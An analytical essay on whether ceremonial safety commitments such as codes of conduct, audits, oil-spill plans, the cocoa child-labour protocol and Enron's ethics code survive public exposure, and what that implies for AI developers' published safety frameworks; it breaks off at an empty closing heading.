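# Do ceremonial safety structures collapse under scrutiny or persist? Evidence from corporate codes, ESG pledges and greenwashing enforcement, and what it predicts for AI safety frameworks

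## What a ceremonial safety structure is and what can happen to it

Companies, hospitals, schools and government agencies keep many rules and offices that outsiders expect, such as a code of conduct, an ethics committee, a safety department or a climate pledge. Some of these direct the work, while others, called ceremonial structures, bring the organisation approval but leave the work much as it was. Sociologists have studied ceremonial structures since the 1970s, mostly to explain why they are so common. A more practical question is what happens to one after someone shows publicly that it has little effect on the work. That question has come up over suppliers' factories, chemical plants and climate pledges, and since 2023 over the safety rules that AI developers write for themselves.

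### Formal structure, legitimacy and ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, begin by distinguishing an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure is "a blueprint for activities" that lists the offices, departments, positions and programmes, along with the goals and policies that tie them together. For example, a hospital's infection-control committee is part of its formal structure, while whether the surgeons wash their hands is a matter of daily work.

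A blueprint that nobody follows can still be worth having because it can bring an organisation legitimacy, meaning that those it depends on, such as regulators, customers, staff and investors, accept it as proper. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is a safety rule, the No Smoking sign. They wrote that these signs protect an organisation from charges of negligence, and at the extreme from having the state close its building, "regardless of their enforcement".

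A ceremonial structure is a policy, office or procedure that an organisation keeps for the approval it brings and that has little effect on what the organisation does. Both conditions are necessary. A safety department that wins contracts but also prevents accidents is not ceremonial, and neither is an ineffective rule that no outsider has heard of, since it brings no approval. A single document can contain both ceremonial and binding clauses.

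### Two ways of being hollow

Sociologists call the gap between structure and work "decoupling". Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the word covers two different gaps.

In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. For example, a café hangs an hourly cleaning chart on the toilet door, but a waiter fills in all the initials at closing time.

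In means–ends decoupling, an organisation follows a rule, but the rule does not achieve its purpose. For example, office workers sort their waste paper every day, but the contractor tips all the bins into the same lorry.

Bromley and Powell thought the gap between means and ends had become the more common and the more consequential of the two. They argued that organisations that cannot tell whether their efforts work become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their main goals. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofit organisations around San Francisco. Eighty of them discussed a strategic plan at some length. The plan had no effect on daily work in 24 of these cases, while planning had become part of the routine in 49. The study calls these 49 cases "symbolic implementation",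 but the category includes plans that achieved their aims, so the figure measures how many plans were in use and gives little indication of how many failed.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to treating ignored rules and ineffective rules as two kinds of decoupling. They argue that an ineffective rule is a technical problem of costs, design and performance, whereas an ignored rule is a problem of how observers grant approval, and they would keep the word "decoupling" for the ignored rule. They have a point about the theory, but anyone judging a safety rule needs both ideas, because fixing one problem can worsen the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explains that the designers of voluntary environmental standards try to stop companies from cheating by writing concrete, uniform rules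 and attaching strong incentives to them. Such rules suit complicated local conditions badly and leave companies little room to adapt, so compliance rises but the standard serves its purpose less well.

An AI safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards based on the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as typically made up of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the developer must put stronger protections in place. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers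 to write, publish and comply with a framework (statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Both gaps can occur with AI safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. A company could fully comply with its framework and still be dangerous.

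### Five kinds of scrutiny and four fates

Scrutiny is any outside check on a commitment. It comes in five kinds:

- *Publicity.* A journalist, a campaign group or a former employee shows in public that conduct departs from the promise.
- *Company-paid audit.* The company hires somebody to check it, and usually settles what the auditor may look at.
- *Independent inspection.* Somebody whom the company neither chooses nor pays comes in and checks, as a state mine inspector does.
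- *Legal liability.* A court or regulator can punish the company for breaking the commitment or for making false statements about it.
- *Access from inside.* Outsiders work within the company for a time, with something close to an employee's view of its documents and people.

How much a reviewer can find depends on what information they can access. Homewood and colleagues sort this information into four layers: structural (organisation charts, public documents), procedural (internal reports), operational (interviews with staff) and technical (the code and monitoring systems). A reviewer limited to the structural layer sees how the work is supposed to be done but will learn little about how it is done. In real cases, different kinds of scrutiny also overlap. A leak can lead to a lawsuit that forces the release of more documents, and afterwards it is hard to tell which of these made the company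 change.

An exposed commitment can then meet one of four fates:

- *It persists unchanged.* The text stays, and so does the conduct.
- *The company withdraws it.* The text goes, or the company stops claiming to follow it.
- *The company rewords it.* The text changes, and the conduct comes no nearer to the original promise.
- *The company makes it real.* The conduct changes until the promise governs it. This is recoupling.

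Text and conduct together define each fate, and outsiders can usually see only the text.

### An invented case

Take a company that makes battery packs for electric bicycles. In year 0 it publishes a safety code, which promises that a technician will test every batch for overheating and that no failed batch will leave the factory. The code helps it win a contract with a large retailer. In year 3 a former technician gives a newspaper the test logs, which show that the company has been testing one batch in ten. By year 6, somebody who follows the company's website and its press coverage would see something like this:

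| Fate | Published code in year 6 | Testing in the factory | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists unchanged | Every batch | One batch in ten | The same page, a statement that safety comes first, a renewed contract |
| Withdrawn | None | Unknown; perhaps one in ten, perhaps more | A dead link, or a line about following industry standards |
| Reworded | "Risk-based testing" | One batch in ten | A new version, perhaps longer than the old one |
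| Made real | Every batch | Every batch | The same page, a statement that safety comes first, a renewed contract |

The top and bottom rows look the same from outside. Accidents might eventually reveal the difference, but slowly. Suppose the company sells 50,000 packs a year and one in 100,000 catches fire, which is one fire every two years on average. If full testing halved the rate, there would be one every four years, and someone reading a decade of news reports could not reliably tell that improvement from luck.

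Rewording and recoupling are easy to confuse as well. A company that had begun to test every batch might publish a new version of its code with more detail about the tests, so the headline "battery maker overhauls safety code" would fit either outcome. Rewording can also make audits misleading. Once the code says "risk-based testing", testing one batch in ten may comply with it. An auditor who compares the factory with the current text will report that the gap has closed, even though the batteries are no safer. To avoid this, the auditor has to compare the factory with the text as it stood on the day of exposure.

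When a company withdraws its safety framework, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it has stopped testing altogether or is testing more than before but prefers not to promise anything a lawyer could quote. Going quiet about environmental goals or performance to avoid challenge is called greenhushing. A renamed framework can also look like a withdrawn one. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Meta's Frontier AI Framework is now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

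Even the outcome in the last row closes only the gap between policy and practice. If the battery packs overheat after two hundred charges and the technicians test new ones, the company does exactly what it promised, but the fires continue.

### Timing a structure's survival

To measure how long a commitment lasted, we need to know when the company adopted it, when somebody first showed publicly that the company's conduct did not match it, and when the company first changed it. If the battery maker rewords its code in year 5, two years after exposure, the code lasted five years. Only the last two help show what exposure does, because the first three measure only how long nobody checked, or how long nobody who checked could make the mismatch public.

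If a code was exposed in year 3 and is still unchanged when the study ends in year 6, it has survived exposure for at least three years, but its full survival time is unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out, or counting them as if they had ended in year 6, makes hollow structures look shorter-lived than they are.

The third date is the hardest to determine. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, lists nine versions of AI developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The policy has persisted as a named document, but its text has changed eight times. Persistence therefore has to be measured for a particular promise, such as a promise to halt development under stated conditions, and one document may contain several promises with different outcomes.

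A change that follows exposure may not have been caused by it. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so some revisions will happen on schedule regardless of press coverage. The law does make revisions easier to date, because a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to AGORA's text. But the date on which conduct changed, if it did, seldom becomes public.

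### Hollow, or sincere and weak

The gap between a rule and what an organization does looks the same whether managers never meant to follow the rule or meant to and could not. Bromley and colleagues found both cases among the nonprofits they studied. The head of a youth centre said of the strategic plan that "it's what other people want". The head of an infertility support group had wanted the plan to work, but then found there was no money to hire the people it called for.

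*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) is the most careful attempt to distinguish deliberate from unintended failures to carry out social-responsibility policies in large companies. The researchers grouped 17 multinationals in twos and threes by industry and size, with at least one company in each group that carried out its policy and at least one that mostly did not. They then interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and unions. Where outsiders knew much less than managers about what happened inside, companies that failed to carry out their policy tended to be "faking it", failing on purpose depending on where managers thought their interests lay. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, companies tended to be "muddling through", failing unintentionally because managers interpreted the situation differently and acted on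 their own interpretations.

Drawing that line took 359 interviews, and ordinary observers have no comparable evidence. Wijen calls a field opaque when outsiders have difficulty seeing what organisations do, tracing what causes what, and measuring the results. The first difficulty hides policy–practice decoupling, and the other two hide means–ends decoupling. Even senior managers and directors may not know whether an AI company follows its framework, according to Homewood and colleagues, so a chief executive can vouch in good faith for a rule the company doesn't follow. Perhaps the best clue for outsiders is what the company does once the gap is public and it can no longer plead ignorance, especially whether it spends money to close the gap.

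### One company or a whole industry

Suppose ten battery makers have safety codes. After the scandal, the disgraced firm drops its code, and over the next two years four others that had none, whose customers have begun to ask about codes, adopt one. The industry now has thirteen codes. Someone studying the disgraced firm would correctly report collapse, while someone counting codes across the industry would correctly report growth.

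The industry count has its own weakness, because organisations in an industry tend to have similar formal structures but may differ a good deal in practice, as Meyer and Rowan pointed out. Thirteen factories with codes might all test every batch, or none might. The written documents can also differ. All twelve AI frameworks that METR compared cover accountability and deployment safeguards, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

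### Three answers

In 1996 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker, whom Haack and Schoeneborn quote, wondered whether a decoupled structure could keep its symbolic power once it was widely known to have almost no effect on behaviour. There are three main answers. The persistence answer is that the structure usually survives exposure, because the people who grant approval want it to exist and seldom act on whether it works. The collapse answer is that exposure destroys the approval that was the structure's only support, and the company soon drops the structure. The recoupling answer is that critics, staff and regulators can hold the company to its public promise, and its conduct slowly comes to match that promise.

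Rewording a promise doesn't fit neatly into persistence, collapse or recoupling. The battery maker's case can be counted as persistence because the company still has a code, as collapse because the original promise is gone, or as recoupling because the company now does what it says. To avoid counting the same case as all three, researchers have to specify beforehand which promise they are studying, which here was the promise to test every batch.

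## The case that hollow structures persist

Meyer and Rowan's explanation of why ceremonial structures are so common also gives reasons to expect them to last, and much of the later case for persistence builds on it. They illustrated the theory mainly with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, and left others to test it.

### Approval, daily work and good faith

According to Meyer and Rowan, people come to see certain professions, programmes and techniques as the rational way to run an organisation, and public opinion, the law and the courts' ideas of negligence reinforce this belief. Adopting these approved forms gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it get loans, grants and customers. For example, a company may commission an economic forecast that nobody there reads or believes. The forecast still reassures investors, and if the company's plan fails, managers can cite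 it as evidence that they acted prudently. A company without a forecast looks careless, even if its plans are better.

The approved forms then interfere with the work. They are general, so a curriculum that the government requires may not suit the children in a particular classroom. They also cost money, and they can contradict one another because an organisation adopts them from different sources. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and thought all of them inadequate. An organisation that refused the approved forms would lose support. If it followed them rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, its staff and customers would soon lose patience. If it admitted that the forms do not fit the work, it would no longer be accepted. If it promised reform, it would concede that its present arrangements are not good enough.

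Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations instead decouple the forms from the work. Managers state goals vaguely, leave the details to professionals and avoid collecting figures on results. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and pays less attention to how many it cures. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud, because people committed to an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and trusting them may be the best way to get that effort.

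Inspection threatens the arrangement because it can turn up facts that are hard to overlook, so organisations keep inspections rare and turn them into formalities. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments cooperate by mostly taking credentials and vague goals at face value. They find trust more stable and predictable than checking, and an agency that looked closely at every college would have to act on what it found.

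Meyer and Rowan also noted that this protection is weaker when outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court case can discredit it, but a school-leaver's education is harder to discredit, so car makers are more exposed to the consequences of bad work than schools are.

On its own, the theory best explains structures that nobody examines closely. Michael Power, Lauren Edelman and Lee Clarke later described how hollow structures can survive closer scrutiny.

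### Failed audits and more auditing

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after Britain had spent two decades extending auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Audited companies kept collapsing without warning during those years, and Power wanted to know why this had not weakened demand for audits.

Part of his answer is that auditors can seldom check the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for checking it. In a hospital, for instance, an auditor might confirm that a committee reviews surgical errors and keeps minutes, without watching an operation. The auditor then gives an opinion, and readers have no easy way to tell whether it is well founded.

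When an audited organisation fails, critics tend to blame the particular auditor or a gap in the rules. They rarely conclude that auditing itself cannot work, because nobody has defined precisely what it should achieve. The usual remedy is a stricter audit that examines more documents. Organisations learn to produce those documents and pass the next audit.

Power interpreted a period of British public life. He did not count how often a failure led to more auditing, or compare those cases with failures that led people to abandon an audit. Some stricter audits presumably do work. His argument is most convincing in explaining why people lose trust in the checker after a failed check but still demand checks. The factory audits that clothing brands have bought since the 1990s offer a way to test it.

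### Courts and compliance offices

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, argued that judges also learn to accept formal procedures as evidence of compliance, even though they can demand other evidence and hear from the people a policy was supposed to protect. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work in very general terms, so employers had to guess what would count as compliance. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) describes how grievance procedures, which handle employee complaints inside the company, became an accepted answer. Professionals promoted the procedures, and employers adopted them to cut costs and signal compliance. Courts then began to treat them as part of what fairness requires, so having a procedure helped an employer in court whether or not it helped the employees.

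Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, looked for judicial deference in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They used the term for cases where a judge infers that an employer did not discriminate from the mere presence of a grievance procedure, an evaluation system or an anti-harassment policy. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on unobservable features of the organisation. Krieger, Best and Edelman, in a 2015 article on the same data, argued that deference helps employers win.

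The study measures how judges reasoned, not whether the procedures worked. A judge who accepted a good procedure without examining it counts the same as one who accepted a sham. The sample leaves out disputes that the parties settled or never took to court, and it ends in 1999. Still, the findings count against the expectation that legal liability will expose hollow structures, because American judges became more willing to accept such structures as evidence over 35 years of litigation.

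### Emergency plans that could not work

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for emergency plans that reassure the public and regulators although nobody has good grounds for thinking they would work. His cases included plans for evacuating cities before a nuclear war and for cleaning up very large oil spills. The planners are not necessarily lying. They extrapolate from what they know about small events, such as a spill in a calm harbour, to events on a completely different scale. Because such events almost never happen, a plan may go untested for decades, but having one on file allows oil tankers to sail immediately.

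Before 1989, Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the pipeline terminal at Valdez, wrote the oil spill response plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska. The plan covered a spill of 200,000 barrels, which Alyeska expected about once in 241 years, and Alyeska promised to have equipment at the scene of a spill within about five hours. State regulators approved the plan. In March 1989, twelve years after the terminal opened, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and lost roughly 260,000 barrels. The barge that should have carried the equipment was unloaded and awaiting repairs. Help took more than twelve hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

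Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required companies to write response plans for a worst-case spill. In its plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which federal regulators approved in 2009, BP claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. The plan listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, though none live in the Gulf, and named as a contact a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. In April 2010 BP's well blew out beneath the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig. The well released at most about 60,000 barrels a day, an eighth of what BP had said it could handle, and skimming boats collected about 3 per cent of the oil. Members of Congress then found walruses in the Gulf plans of three other large oil companies.

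After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, the oil companies in Prince William Sound set up permanent response crews, ran regular drills and sent tugs to escort loaded tankers, while a citizens' council that they had to fund monitored them. Alaska ended up with a much stronger response system, while the Gulf had implausible plans. The two places differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Alaskans who had lived through a spill now had the money and the standing to keep checking the companies' work.

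### The chocolate industry's promise on child labour

Oil-spill plans go untested for years at a time, but the chocolate industry's promise on child labour came under repeated scrutiny for almost two decades.

In June 2001 Knight Ridder newspapers reported that children were working as slaves on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, which supplied more than 40 per cent of the world's cocoa exports. That summer Representative Eliot Engel won a House vote to give the US Food and Drug Administration $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without child slavery. The chocolate companies protested that nobody could do this within the year the amendment allowed. Senator Tom Harkin (2002), in *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor*, recalled summoning the companies and telling them what they would have to do to avoid legislation in the Senate. Two trade associations signed the resulting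 Harkin–Engel Protocol, a voluntary agreement, in September 2001. Executives of eight companies, including Hershey and Nestlé's American chocolate business, personally endorsed it, and the labelling law went no further.

The Protocol's early deadlines called mostly for statements, surveys and new bodies. The industry and its partners signed a joint statement by December 2001, as required, and in 2002 the industry set up a foundation, the International Cocoa Initiative. The most important deadline was 1 July 2005, when the industry was to have standards in operation for certifying publicly that cocoa had been grown "without any of the worst forms of child labor". The industry announced beforehand that it would meet this deadline, in a statement preserved in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chocolate/Cocoa Industry Provides Progress Report on Responsible Cocoa Farming*.

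It missed that deadline and the three that replaced it:

| Agreed | Deadline | What the industry or its partners promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | July 2005 | Standards for certifying cocoa as free of the worst forms of child labour | Missed; small pilot projects only |
| July 2005 | July 2008 | A certification system covering half the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana | Missed; surveys done, independent verification unfinished |
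| June 2008 | End of 2010 | An independently verified certification process across both countries' cocoa sectors | Missed |
| September 2010 | 2020 | A 70 per cent cut in the worst forms of child labour in cocoa in both countries | Missed; child labour had become more common |

The promise changed along with the dates. In the first *Joint Statement* (Harkin and Engel, 2005), the two legislators and the industry still spoke of a certification system, though for only half the growing areas. In the later *Joint Statement* (Harkin and Engel, 2008), "certification" meant government surveys of how common child labour was. This was "not the same as product certification", in which auditors vouch for the cocoa in a particular product. Under the new meaning, a district could go through certification even if the survey found that a third of its children were doing dangerous work.

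By the next day, a number of organisations and some chocolate companies had written to the two politicians to object to how the big companies had defined "certification", according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Organizations, Companies Send Letters to Harkin, Engel Concerning Cocoa "Certification"* (2008). In *Cocoa Industry Fails to Deliver on July 1, 2008 Child Labor Commitments*, the Forum, a campaign group, described the Protocol as "weakened and extended" after the first missed deadline and pointed out that the companies had now missed the second.

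The Protocol survived these failures partly because its sponsors stood by it. In 2005 both said they were disappointed, but Engel also said he was "comfortable" that the industry was committed to moving forward. An industry-funded oversight group had just published a report that Harkin called discouraging, and they agreed to add another overseer, this time an independent one, a role that Tulane University took on. When Tulane reported in October 2008, the two men responded that the Protocol had to continue, as the International Labor Rights Forum's *Harkin, Engel say child labor protocol must continue* (2008) records. A new monitor followed each failure, as Power's argument would predict.

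The Protocol led to some work, but on a small scale. By 2008 the International Cocoa Initiative was working in 223 communities in the two countries. In 2005 the industry committed a little over $5 million a year to certification and to programmes for the region's 1.5 million cocoa-farming families, or about three dollars per family.

In 2010 the parties changed their goal from certifying cocoa to reducing child labour. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Declaration of Joint Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* brought in the governments of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, and its accompanying plan set the 70 per cent goal. The department later paid NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to measure progress. In April 2020 Reuters obtained a draft that put the number of children working in cocoa at more than 2 million. Ghana's cocoa regulator rejected the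 findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Child labour increases over the decade on cocoa farms* (2020).

The final report, in October 2020, put the number at about 1.56 million. The share of children in child labour among farming households in the cocoa-growing areas had risen from 31 to 45 per cent between 2008 and 2019, as Whoriskey (2020) reported in *Much of the world's chocolate supply relies on more than a million child workers*. Hazardous work, which made up most of what the parties had promised to cut by 70 per cent, rose almost as much. Cocoa production grew by about 62 per cent over the same decade, which raised the demand for labour, so the figures might have risen even more without the programmes.

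Six men from Mali sued Nestlé and Cargill in American courts, saying that traffickers had taken them as children to work on Ivorian cocoa farms. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that their case could not go ahead because too little of the conduct they complained of had happened in the United States. The Labor Department hired the American Institutes for Research, whose *Progress Indicator Report* proposes new ways of measuring efforts against child labour in cocoa. Harkin and Engel have both left Congress. In 2026 some chocolate carries the label of a private scheme such as Fairtrade, but the industry-wide certification due in July 2005 still does not exist.

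Congress continued to accept a voluntary agreement in place of a law, even though the promise to certify cocoa lasted less than four years in its original form. The companies and their sponsors reworded it on the day it fell due. The case also counts against one detail of Meyer and Rowan's theory, that promising reform is a poor way to keep approval because it admits that the present arrangements are inadequate. The chocolate industry made that admission in 2005 and 2008, and each time setting a new date was enough to keep approval.

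### What the argument predicts once somebody inspects

In cocoa, the Protocol survived even though Tulane and NORC carried out inspections and published their findings. Neither could punish a company, and the politicians best placed to revive the labelling law had put their own names to the Protocol. If they had declared it dead, they would have had to start again with nothing. Taken alone, Meyer and Rowan's statement that evaluation "accompanies and produces illegitimacy" suggests that a thorough inspection should bring a hollow structure down, but the cocoa case shows that inspection is not always enough.

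The outsiders in Edelman's and Clarke's cases were in a similar position. A judge who rejects a grievance procedure as evidence has to find some other way to decide whether the employer discriminated. A regulator who rejects an oil-spill plan has to stop the drilling. The case for persistence is therefore better stated as the claim that a hollow structure survives exposure when the people who approve it would lose more by rejecting it than by accepting another promise.

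If this argument is right, companies that expect an inspection will try to influence who inspects them and what the inspectors may see. Approvers who receive a bad report will usually ask for a new plan, a new date or a new monitor. Hollow structures will be less likely to persist where outsiders can test the result cheaply and take their business elsewhere. The retailer that buys from the battery maker, for example, could test fifty packs itself and change suppliers if they overheated. A single company's collapse is weak evidence either way. Enron's code of ethics lost its purpose when Enron failed, but other companies kept theirs.

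The argument would be wrong if approvers who had a lot to lose by rejecting a structure regularly rejected it anyway once they knew it was hollow. It would also be wrong if companies in that position regularly paid to make the promise true under no pressure beyond the bad publicity. To test this, researchers would have to list promises when they are exposed as hollow and follow all of them for, say, five years. The cocoa and oil spill cases cannot settle the question, because they are famous partly for having gone wrong more than once, and people seldom write books about a plan that a company quietly dropped after one bad headline. Researchers would also have to treat rewording as carefully as in the battery maker's case. If they count a survey of child labour as the same promise as a guarantee that cocoa involves none, they will almost never find a collapse.

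## The case that exposure brings hollow structures down

On the collapse view, a hollow structure is kept to win approval and cannot survive once that approval is lost. In the strongest version of this view, the structure also helps cause its own exposure by encouraging the misconduct that outsiders later discover.

### How a hollow programme encourages misconduct

*The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) develops this version of the argument from a case study of a large American life insurer whose agents had deceived customers on a wide scale. The company had rules, training and staff meant to keep employees within the law, but it had decoupled this compliance programme from its core business of selling policies.

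Suppose an agent sells a customer a life insurance policy by calling it a savings plan. The customer complains, the compliance office files the complaint, and the agent keeps the commission. Other agents notice and conclude that they can ignore the compliance office. Regulators and customers know only that the office exists, so they assume somebody is checking the agents. MacLean and Behnam call this a "legitimacy facade". The deception spreads behind it as experienced agents teach it to recruits, and eventually it becomes the normal way to sell insurance at the company. But as the number of deceived customers grows, some go to regulators, lawyers or newspapers, and the company loses the approval that the compliance office had brought it.

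Meyer and Rowan also expected staff to work without much checking, but they thought committed people would use this freedom to do the job well. The two accounts may fit different workplaces. A teacher who ignores an unsuitable curriculum has little to gain by teaching badly, whereas an agent on commission earns more by misleading customers. A hollow rule is therefore more likely to cause a scandal if it forbids something profitable.

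Other research supports the claim that hollow programmes affect staff. In *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, MacLean, Litzky and Holderness studied 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where companies had adopted an ethics programme without carrying it out, employees thought less of the programme, were more cynical about the organisation and behaved less ethically. These are correlations, and may partly arise because people who already distrust their employer judge its ethics programme more harshly. NYU's *The (Il)legitimacy of Compliance?* describes how contempt for compliance can spread in a company when supervision is weak and influential colleagues pass on their excuses.

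Strict enforcement does not necessarily prevent this. The legal scholar Todd Haugh argues in *The Criminalization of Compliance* that many compliance programmes imitate criminal law and employees then see them as illegitimate, which makes it easier for people who think of themselves as good to justify breaking the rules. If Haugh is right, a company could respond to exposure by policing its staff harder and end up with more misconduct.

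The weakest part of MacLean and Behnam's argument is the claim that misconduct is then discovered. They studied one company, whose misconduct had already come to light. Other insurers may have had equally hollow programmes and honest agents, or dishonest agents whom nobody caught. The case shows how a hollow programme can lead to a scandal, but not how often this happens.

### What exposure costs a company

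Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, tested how people react when a company's conduct contradicts its promises. Participants read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it, some starting with the statement and others with the report. They then rated how hypocritical and how socially responsible the company seemed, and how they felt about it. The contradiction made the company look hypocritical in either order, but more so when the statement came first. A statement meant to win approval could therefore harm the company.

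The penalty in these experiments is a lower questionnaire rating, which is hard to convert into lost sales. Participants also had nothing to lose by condemning the company, whereas a real customer may have to find another supplier and a regulator may have to close a plant.

Later experiments also generally found that inconsistency makes a company look hypocritical, but people's reactions varied. In *Effects of inconsistent CSR information on customers' attitudes* (2020), perceived hypocrisy again explained part of the damage to customers' attitudes, and a good reputation reduced that damage. Demasi and Voegtlin (2022), in *When the private and the public self don't align*, found that people's anger and their willingness to try to change the company's behaviour depended on their moral identity and personality. A well-liked company may therefore suffer little from a broken promise that would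 badly hurt an unfamiliar one.

Share prices give a better idea of the financial cost. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misleading accounts. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Karpoff, Lee and Martin attributed only 36 cents of the extra loss to expected legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation, which means fewer sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers.

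By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties would cost them, with little sign of a further loss from damage to their reputations.

The difference probably depends on who was hurt. Investors who have been misled about profits will be wary of the company's next accounts, while someone who buys a company's paint is no worse off because its factory polluted a river in another state. Both studies measured the cost of misconduct rather than of having a hollow policy, but they suggest that exposure is most dangerous to a company when it depends on the people it deceived. The life insurer had deceived its own customers, whereas the victims in the cocoa industry were children in West Africa, who had no say in whether Congress kept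 accepting the Harkin–Engel Protocol.

### Whether companies expect to be caught

If exposure harms companies, they should be more careful about presenting a misleading image where many people are watching. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, tested this by studying selective disclosure, in which a company publishes many figures on its minor environmental impacts and leaves out the serious ones. Their data covered 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

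Their measure of selective disclosure is the share of relevant figures that a company publishes minus the share of its environmental damage that those figures cover. Suppose a cement maker publishes eight of ten relevant figures, but the missing two account for 90 per cent of its damage. It has published 80 per cent of the figures but they cover only 10 per cent of the damage, so its selective disclosure is 70 percentage points.

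Marquis and colleagues found that the worst polluters were less selective in what they disclosed, although they have the most to hide, and attributed this to the closer attention that regulators and campaigners pay them. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), a shorter account of the research, reports that heavy polluters were especially unlikely to disclose selectively if they were in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties and political rights, or if their shares were listed on a foreign stock exchange. These findings do not mean that every company in a closely watched country is more candid.

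The study supports the idea that scrutiny discourages hollow disclosure, though countries with a free press and active campaigners also differ in their laws and industries. It is less informative about what happens after exposure, because it did not follow companies that had been caught. A low score is also not always a sign of honesty, since companies that publish nothing score zero, just like those that publish everything.

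According to *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024), the prevailing view is that poor environmental performers publicise good news and hide bad news because investors may penalise them for revealing it. Marquis and colleagues' results suggest that the heaviest polluters, at least, find this hard to get away with.

### Enron's code and section 406

The code of ethics at Enron, a Texas energy company, is a famous example of a hollow structure that fell after exposure. The company issued the 64-page code to its staff in July 2000. In the foreword, the chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote of the company's reputation, "Let's keep that reputation high."

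The code was not Enron's first. In 1999 the board had twice waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run private partnerships that did business with Enron. Fastow made millions of dollars from them, and Enron used them to keep losses out of its accounts.

Enron's shares peaked at $90.75 in August 2000, a month after the code came out, and were worth 67 cents by January 2002, according to the CFA Institute's *The Enron Code of Ethics Handbook from July 2000* (2013). Enron announced a large quarterly loss in October 2001, admitted in November that it had overstated its earnings by several hundred million dollars, and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

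Enron collapsed within two months of exposure because lenders and trading partners abandoned it. They no longer believed its accounts and feared that it could not pay them. The hollow code did not cause the collapse, and it disappeared only because the company did.

Congress then passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 406 required the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to make companies disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers and, if not, explain why. The Commission extended this to chief executives in 2003. Many large companies already had codes, but later that year, within two years of Enron's bankruptcy, the Commission approved rules that require companies listed on the main American stock exchanges to have a code for all their directors, officers and employees.

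In a similar case forty years earlier, General Electric had a written policy, Directive 20.5, that forbade employees to fix prices with competitors, and managers signed statements promising to follow it. In 1961 a court sent several executives from General Electric and rival firms to jail for fixing the prices of electrical equipment. Lawyers then advised other companies to set up antitrust compliance programmes, and many did.

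According to *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026), organisations have almost uniformly adopted compliance programmes in areas of significant enforcement, such as bribery, money laundering and privacy. Many of these programmes assume that perfect compliance is impossible and tolerate some misconduct.

Exposure can destroy a company and still make hollow structures like its own more common. Investors stopped trusting Enron, but legislators and regulators still believed that a responsible company should have a code of ethics. Their remedy was stricter codes, just as the remedy for the failed audits that Power studied was stricter auditing.

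### A narrower claim about collapse

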